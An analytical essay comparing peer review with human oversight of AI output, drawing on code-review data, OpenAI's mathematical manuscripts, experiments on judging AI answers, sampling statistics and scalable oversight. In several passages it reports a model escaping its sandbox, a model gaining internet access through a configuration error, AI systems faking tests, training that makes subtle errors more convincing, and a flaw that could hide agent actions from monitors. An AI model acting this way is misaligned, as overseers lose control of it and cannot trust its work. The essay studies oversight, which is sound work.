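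Audits could also deter weak submissions in the feedback loop. If the journal audited 10% of accepted papers, and weak papers always failed and lost their authors the whole gain, acceptance would be worth 45 points to those authors instead of 50. Submitting would then be worthwhile only with at least a 22% chance of acceptance, so the author at the 40th percentile, who has a 21% chance, wouldn't submit. This works only if audits detect the weakness that reviewers missed. An audit can show that code doesn't run or that a theorem is false, but it can't easily show that a paper was too unimportant to publish.

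## Field evidence from experts checking AI output

Software companies log who reviewed each change to their code, how long the review took and whether anyone later undid the change. These logs provide some of the measurements that the models of peer review lack. The evidence from mathematics and AI research consists of a few recent cases. Researchers have also run experiments on how well people judge AI answers.

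### Code review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged into the main code.

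The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and attributed a smaller increase, about 1.46-fold, to AI use. They regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

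The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The table starts with 100 pull requests and applies the shares that He and colleagues report.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1-fold |
| Human review with written comments | 39 | 65 | 1.7-fold |
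| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9-fold |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9-fold |

Commented reviews grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer kept writing about three a month, while approving roughly twice as many changes without comment. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that AI tools reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. An approval without comment doesn't prove the reviewer skipped the code, since a correct change may need no comment. But the changes were getting larger, which would normally give reviewers more to discuss.

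Human review also took longer. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final decision than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among changes that received written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered further only because more changes skipped this kind of review.

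AI-written code changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. This suggests that review coverage fell because of the volume of changes, not because reviewers trusted AI more than they trusted their colleagues.

### What merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, but they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more weak changes, or developers may have abandoned more changes because AI made them easy to write. A stable merge rate would not have been reassuring either, because the rate also stays high when reviewers approve everything.

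A revert undoes a change after it has entered the code. Across the company, reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. But He and colleagues estimate that the number of reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold.

The number of bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after one of their AI-written changes than in the week after one of their other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were busier in general.

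These results are good evidence against a sudden rise in faults that developers notice and consider serious enough to undo. They are much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has noticed, and people who read less of the code will probably notice fewer. The share of AI-written changes rose fastest after November 2025, so many of them had been in use for less than six months when the data ended. A security hole or code that is hard to maintain may take longer than that to cause trouble. At Hindawi, the median retraction came 16 months after publication.

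The company could test this by having a second developer closely review a random sample of changes that colleagues had approved without comment. It could also plant known errors, as the *BMJ* study did, to see whether reviewers catch a smaller share when they have more to read.

### AI review at OpenAI and in open-source projects

OpenAI has an AI system review every pull request in its internal code. In a talk about this system, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reports that over 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. A positive reaction means that a comment seemed useful, but the reactions do not measure how many bugs the system missed.

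Checking the AI reviewer's comments can also be slow. Several times, Trębacz thought a comment on her own code was wrong and needed an hour to find out that it was right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to assess the comments found it hard to judge code they hadn't written and didn't maintain. Trębacz therefore proposes that the system comment only when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort of checking the comment plus the likely harm if it is wrong.

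Trębacz says that people have already begun to rely on the AI reviewer to verify code, and may take its approval to mean that the code is safe. OpenAI monitors how many of the issues the reviewer raises remain unresolved, and Trębacz did not consider this a prominent problem in late 2025. The reviewer is also part of Codex, the same model that writes much of the code. Codex may therefore miss the kinds of mistakes it makes, or learn to write code that its own review doesn't flag.

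Evidence from public repositories is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI use. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

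The review rate for "fleet operators", the study's term for what are presumably people running many AI agents at once, fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole gap between them and the 80% average. By the end of the period, 17% of all pull requests showed traces of AI. The true share may be higher, because AI-written changes that left no trace would count as human work, which would also make the two groups look more alike.

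*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people made with AI closed without any explicit review. Maintainers usually take longer over changes from people who own little of a project's code, but when the changes were AI-assisted, these contributors got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. Some of their changes may have been trivial, and the study recommends examining which tasks different contributors use AI for.

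### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased AI model. They form 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

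The day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others to repair proofs and correct claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

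Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because nobody seems to have published how many manuscripts independent experts have checked. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 in his area and considered seven relevant, only one of which had a formally verified proof. Even finding the right manuscripts takes effort. OpenAI's guide to the collection runs to about 40 pages, and one mathematician found reading the list of abstracts overwhelming.

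Formal proofs remove part of the checking that experts must do. OpenAI wrote many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) points out that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the 722 to be correct or fixable, but worries about serious errors in the results without Lean proofs.

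If 58% of the manuscripts lack a Lean proof, people would have to check those manuscripts, about 420 in all, by hand. At an assumed 40 hours each, that would take roughly 16,800 hours, or about nine specialists working full-time for a year. It could take much longer, since mathematicians often need months or years to accept a major result. No group of nine people would have the expertise to check results in so many fields.

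OpenAI has released results faster than it has produced Lean proofs for them. In August it released solutions to ten old problems, all with complete Lean proofs, according to Quartz (2026). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, argued that OpenAI should have announced the verified October manuscripts first. OpenAI says it will keep adding Lean proofs, so the share of results without one may fall. Producing a Lean proof can be fast. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

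Lean can confirm that the formal Navier–Stokes proof follows from its definitions, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

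Lean also does little to make a proof understandable. A senior colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin", according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. An editor who rejected them for being hard to understand would save time but might discard correct results.

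Some of this difficulty would remain if there were more reviewers. OpenAI says its model has also proved part of another famous problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics, in 1,147 pages. A committee of five physicists is keeping the proof private until it is convinced the proof is correct. At ten pages a day, one reader would need 115 working days to read it, and splitting the pages among several readers would help only if the parts make sense separately.

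Mathematicians also lack the information to estimate how often the model is wrong. OpenAI has not published the model's attempts at the problems it failed to solve, though Sutherland says the company should. These attempts would show whether the model usually detects its own failures or often produces convincing false proofs. One association of mathematicians has urged its colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. If many do, OpenAI will have fewer willing checkers even though the number of qualified ones is unchanged.

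### Checkers who already know the answer

Experts can check AI research more easily if they have already worked on the same question. In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, mathematicians set ten research problems they had solved themselves. OpenAI's model attempted all ten. After hearing from experts, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct, but another that it had been confident in was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Several others were still under review. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

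In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions from two unpublished AI studies and asked the researchers who had conducted those studies to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an agent can finish the practical work of a study without producing research that an expert accepts.

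Neither test shows much about how well ordinary reviewers would do, because the authors had spent months on the questions and had their own results for comparison. When an agent investigates something new, no one has already done that work, and a reviewer has to rely on whatever evidence the agent provides.

That evidence is often incomplete. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research, mostly in computing. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had released random seeds or records of individual steps, which are needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% had any reported method for checking whether a result was new. Where this information is missing, a reviewer would have to reconstruct it or accept the claim without it. The sample is small, and the researchers who classified the systems agreed less often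 about novelty checks than about which files developers had released.

### Experiments on people who judge AI answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can evaluate an AI system that knows more than they do. In their first experiment, 192 online participants answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Participants knew that it was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage.

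In the second experiment, participants read GPT-4's long answers and researched them online. One group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, so more time and access to sources did not reliably prevent mistakes.

An evaluator also has to do better than simply accepting every answer. Suppose that an AI system is right on a share *p* of two-choice questions. A person who checks its answers catches a share *h* of the wrong ones and wrongly overrules a share *f* of the right ones. Checking improves accuracy only if

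(1 − *p*) × *h* > *p* × *f*

A person who corrects half of an AI system's errors and overrules a tenth of its correct answers raises accuracy to 80% if the system is right 75% of the time, but lowers it to 88% if the system is right 95% of the time. Checking may still be worthwhile if a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, but the person checking has to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones as the system improves.

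This may explain some earlier, more optimistic results. In a 2022 experiment, people working with an AI system did better than people or the system alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants probably contributed knowledge that the system lacked. On factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the system were less likely to answer correctly, and a replication found the same pattern. Participants could have done well by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the system's otherwise, but that strategy stops helping once the system knows everything they do.

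Recchia and colleagues also cite experiments in which an AI adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. With stronger advisers, judges agreed more often and were less accurate. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human feedback made its wrong answers more convincing to evaluators who had little time.

These experiments mostly tested people without specialist knowledge and used models far weaker than today's. A mathematician who checks a proof in her own field may be much harder to mislead. But specialists who review papers outside their subject, as some conference reviewers do, may be more like the participants.

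### Evidence on each of the five claims

The table shows how far each kind of evidence bears on the five claims drawn from peer review.

| Claim | Code review | 722 manuscripts | Research agents | Judging experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing experts lag behind output | Supported | Supported over a short period | Untested | Untested |
| Less experienced people fill the gap | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
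| Overloaded checkers take shortcuts or delegate | Supported | Suggested by a few comments | Untested | Deference found, but overload not tested |
| Producers adapt to weak checking | No sign of splitting work | Untested | Untested | Supported for AI training |
| Failures surface late and in bulk | Untested | In bulk, but within a day | Untested | Untested |

The result on splitting work is only weak evidence against the fourth claim. The software company's target counted merged pull requests, so its developers could have reached it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They did not do this, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But they may still have written less careful code once fewer people examined it.

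The three withdrawn manuscripts are a small example of one mistake spreading to several results. OpenAI withdrew them within a day, but their release had attracted worldwide attention. Far fewer people may be looking for mistakes in ordinary code or in an internal research project.

Researchers could test the second claim with existing records. He et al. had job titles for most current employees and used them to compare how much AI increased each group's output. The same records could show whether junior developers took on a larger share of the reviewing as the load doubled, and whether junior or senior developers approved more changes without comment.

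## Where peer review and AI oversight differ

An AI developer controls more of the checking process than an editor does. It runs the system that produces the work, can pay the people who check it, and can use what they find to change the system. But AI systems work much faster than authors, and training can leave them with the mistakes that checkers are least likely to notice.

### Slowing production

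A journal can reject papers and a conference can limit submissions, but neither can stop people from writing papers and sending them elsewhere. An AI developer, however, can run fewer agents or stop training if its checkers fall behind. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models at least twice in 2026. It paused in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

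Both pauses were responses to incidents, so they don't show that a developer would slow down merely because it had too few checkers. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on risks can keep up. He also warns that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the pace to companies competing for market share and investors' money.

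Journals face a similar problem when they compete for strong authors. Developers could agree on a common pace, but Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). In November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### Paying and training experts

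Most journals rely on volunteer reviewers, whereas AI developers hire experts. Mercor, which supplies these experts, pays them an average of $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. The journal trials gave only weak evidence that payment produces more reviews.

Mercor's own figures suggest that higher pay attracts more expert work. In January, its website listed average pay of $86 an hour and total payments of about $2 million a day, according to Fortune (2026). By September, it was paying more than $4 million a day. If the figures are comparable, hourly pay rose by 29% and expert hours rose by about 55%, from 23,000 a day to 36,000. At three hours each, the 90,822 reviews for ICML 2026 would have taken about 272,000 hours, which Mercor's experts now work in about eight days.

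Some of these experts may have come from Mercor's competitors, and much of their work is writing problems too hard for a model to solve. Mercor's chief executive also says that AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as he can supply. He benefits from describing demand as strong, but if he is right, even these rates have not ended the shortage.

Training more experts takes time. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give an example in which a team loses 10% of its checking skill each period and new training takes four periods to help. To have enough skill until then, the team must start with 37% more than it needs. A developer that waits for a shortage before training anyone will therefore have too little skill for several periods.

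Experts may also lose skill when AI takes over their routine work, a problem that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls a central dilemma. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance for other procedures, and in 22.4% afterward. Differences between patients may explain part of the fall. Peer reviewers are less likely to lose skill this way as long as they still do research themselves.

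### Reusing judgments

A peer review helps an editor decide about one paper but does little for the next. An AI developer can train a model on experts' judgments, and the model can apply what it learns to outputs that no expert has seen. Experts can also write rubrics, lists of criteria that an AI system can use to grade any number of answers. In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Mercor's chief executive discusses why developers need rubrics more than raw text.

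*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a way to reuse judgments with a statistical guarantee. Experts evaluate a set of pilot answers, and the method uses their evaluations to compare rules for releasing AI answers without a human check. It picks the rule that releases the most answers while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit, and it limits the probability that the rule it picks breaks this limit. In the simplest case, with one rule and a 1% limit, about 300 correct answers in a row would give 95% confidence. An organisation could then release a million similar answers, of which up to 10,000 might be wrong.

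Reusing expert judgment also repeats the experts' mistakes. A reviewer who misjudges a paper affects one decision, whereas a bad criterion in a rubric affects every answer an AI system grades with it.

### Machine checks and planted errors

Computers can test code and verify formal proofs, as they did for many of OpenAI's recent mathematical results. They can check human work the same way, so the advantage depends more on the subject than on who produced the work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that open-ended agent work often lacks steps with a clearly right answer. AI systems can also exploit automatic checks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites reports of systems that faked tests or left programs incomplete.

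Developers can plant known errors in the checkers' regular work to see how many they catch. Researchers did this once with *BMJ* reviewers, but a journal that did it routinely would use up its volunteers' time. The test can be fairly small. If checkers catch all of 29 planted errors, an organisation can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of such errors, by the formula in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026). To be equally confident that they catch at least 95%, the organisation would need them to catch all of 59.

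Gan and Gan recommend including correct work in the test, because a checker who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests also comparing how often people overrule a machine with how often it is wrong. Someone who never overrules a machine that makes mistakes isn't really reviewing its work.

These tests measure only how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible sign of failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of those defects.

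### What random checks can establish

A developer can learn how often a model fails without checking everything it produces. If a model fails once in 1,000 outputs, the chance that *n* random checks include no failure is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% at

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

About 3,000 checks therefore give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, whether the model has produced a million outputs or 100 million. For other failure rates, the number of checks is roughly three divided by the rate. The table assumes that each check takes ten minutes.

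| Failure rate | Random checks | Expert hours | Failures in 100 million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 500,000 | 100 |

Sampling suits AI oversight better than peer review. A sample of 3,000 would have been 14% of NeurIPS submissions in 2025, and the conference would still have had to decide on all the others. For a model with 100 million outputs, the same sample would be 0.003%. The outputs also all come from one model, so a developer that finds a failure may be able to prevent similar ones by retraining that model.

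If the developer finds no failures in 3,000 checks, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it finds three, the best estimate is 1 in 1,000, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 340.

These calculations assume that people recognise every failure they see. If they notice only 30%, roughly the share of major errors that *BMJ* reviewers found, they need about 10,000 checks instead of 3,000. If they can't recognise a failure at all, no number of checks is enough. The results also apply only to the model and kinds of task sampled, so a developer has to sample again after a major update.

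Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) concludes from its calculations that very low rates are practically impossible to rule out without an extremely large sample. According to *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the United States requires civilian aircraft to have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that an AI agent met a similar standard, experts would have to examine about 300,000 hours of its work without finding a serious failure.

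Random checks estimate the failure rate but do not catch every failure. In every row of the table, the checks would include only about three failures on average, and nearly all the others would go unnoticed. This may be acceptable for small mistakes that users can correct, but not when a single failure does serious harm, such as an agent deleting a hospital's records.

Reviewers have to keep up with the volume to catch individual failures. In an example from *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, people can review 600 cases a day and notice 85% of the failures in those cases. They catch 85% of all failures if the system handles 600 cases a day, but only 31% if it handles 1,644. Keeping losses within the organisation's limit at the higher volume would take 1,451 reviews a day. A developer could save time by checking every high-stakes action and only a sample of the rest, provided it can tell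 in advance which actions are high-stakes.

### Speed and shared errors

Conference reviewers have weeks to read a paper, and a delay rarely does much harm, but an AI agent can take an irreversible action before anyone reads about it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents already act too fast and too often for the person who is legally responsible for them. AI monitors could keep pace, but they are subject to the same risks as the agents they watch, and noticing a problem isn't enough to prevent it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reading finished outputs, so they need to supervise the work as it happens.

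The amount of human checking doesn't have to grow as fast as an AI system's output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test in *READY or Not* (2026) of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Presumably the second was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong. A developer could therefore save expert time by improving how a system chooses what to refer to people, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

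Errors are also more likely to repeat across AI outputs than across papers by different authors. Suppose 100 people independently assess whether a chemical is safe, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. Most of them will almost certainly be right. But if 100 copies of a model all rely on the same mistaken assumption 5% of the time, there is a 5% chance that they are all wrong, and their agreement would look reassuring.

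When copies of an AI model share a mistaken assumption, an expert who finds it in one copy has found it in all of them, and the developer can correct them together. A journal editor who finds a mistake in one paper can't correct it in other people's papers. This advantage helps only if somebody discovers the error before people act on the results.

### Training on approval

Authors learn what reviewers like from years of acceptances and rejections. AI training can adjust a model directly towards whatever evaluators approve, including mistakes they fail to notice. For example, suppose a model makes 900 obvious errors, all of which evaluators catch, and 100 subtle ones, all of which they miss. Training on the evaluators' judgments reduces the obvious errors to 90 but leaves all 100 subtle ones. The model now makes 81% fewer errors, but the evaluators catch only 47% of the remaining errors,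 compared with 90% before training, although they are as skilled as before.

Training could also make subtle errors more common if those errors help the model win approval. A developer can partly guard against this by reserving some expert judgments for evaluating the model rather than training it, and by giving those experts more time. This won't reveal mistakes that all the experts miss. Tests with planted errors can also be misleading here, because people tend to plant errors they already know how to recognise.

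### Work that few experts can judge

Reviewers usually know roughly as much about a subject as the authors do, but AI systems increasingly produce work that few specialists could match. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, trains models by writing problems he is convinced no model will solve within two years. Dagens PS reports that the latest version of ChatGPT then produces an answer in half an hour. Grechuk is well placed to check answers to his own problems, but a developer may have nobody as well placed to check the answer to a question no expert has studied.

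Experts with different specialties may be able to judge together what none of them can judge alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses specialists' judgments that an answer is wrong, which they can often make without knowing the right answer. Suppose an AI system chooses between five possible diagnoses, each from a different branch of medicine. For each patient, a specialist rules out one of the four wrong diagnoses, selected at random. When the system is wrong, there is a one-in-four chance that it chose the ruled-out diagnosis. So if it chooses the ruled-out diagnosis for 5% of patients, its error rate is about 20%.

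This works for questions with a fixed list of answers but is harder to apply to a long proof or a research plan. It also estimates an error rate without showing which of the remaining answers are wrong. Another proposal is to have weaker AI systems supervise slightly stronger ones, which then supervise still stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* notes that most claims about the safety of this approach have been qualitative, whereas safety standards for aircraft and other risky technologies are numerical.

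### Fewer outside readers

After a journal publishes a paper, other researchers can find mistakes that the reviewers missed. Much AI output never reaches such an audience. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that developers use powerful models internally before releasing them, so rules that apply only at release do not cover this internal use. Even people inside the company may read little of the output. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

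Outside evaluators could replace some of these missing readers. Amodei proposes giving them permanent, employee-like access to each leading AI company. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research have already reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found several vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One vulnerability could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

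A small team with good access can find things the public never could, but it can't read everything or match the range of expertise among a journal's readers. Publication isn't a dependable safeguard either, given the long delays before retractions.

### Two views of scalable oversight

Researchers define scalable oversight in two ways. A 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which *Comprehension Audits* cites, treats it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The second definition is less about using human time efficiently than about judging what humans cannot.

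Shlegeris (2024) defends the first view in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. He argues that people could eventually understand most individual actions of early transformative AI systems if they spent enough time on them, but that those systems will take too many actions for experts to spend more than a little time on each. With 10,000 expert hours and a million actions, experts could spend 36 seconds on each action, or an hour each on 10,000 of them. The developer might prefer the second option if its models can learn a lot from a few careful judgments, and Shlegeris calls for research on how this changes as models grow. He also notes that a slow judgment may be useless even if experts have time to make it, because an agent might be waiting for approval.

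The second view matters more if AI systems produce work that experts would misjudge however long they spent on it. Anthropic proposed studying this before such systems exist, using tasks that specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and current AI systems cannot. Researchers can then test whether the non-specialists succeed with AI help by comparing their answers with the specialists'. That comparison is no longer available once the AI system surpasses the specialists too.

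Peer review is a precedent mainly for the problem of having more work than experts can check. This may also be the more urgent problem, since *Comprehension Audits* argues that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. The paper finds no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production.

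The two problems overlap in practice. Shlegeris acknowledges that if checking an action would cost more than a developer's whole budget, it doesn't matter whether experts could have understood it in principle. A journal that can't find anyone able to judge a paper can decline to publish it. A developer could likewise refuse to use AI work that nobody can judge, but might then lose some of the most valuable work its systems can do.
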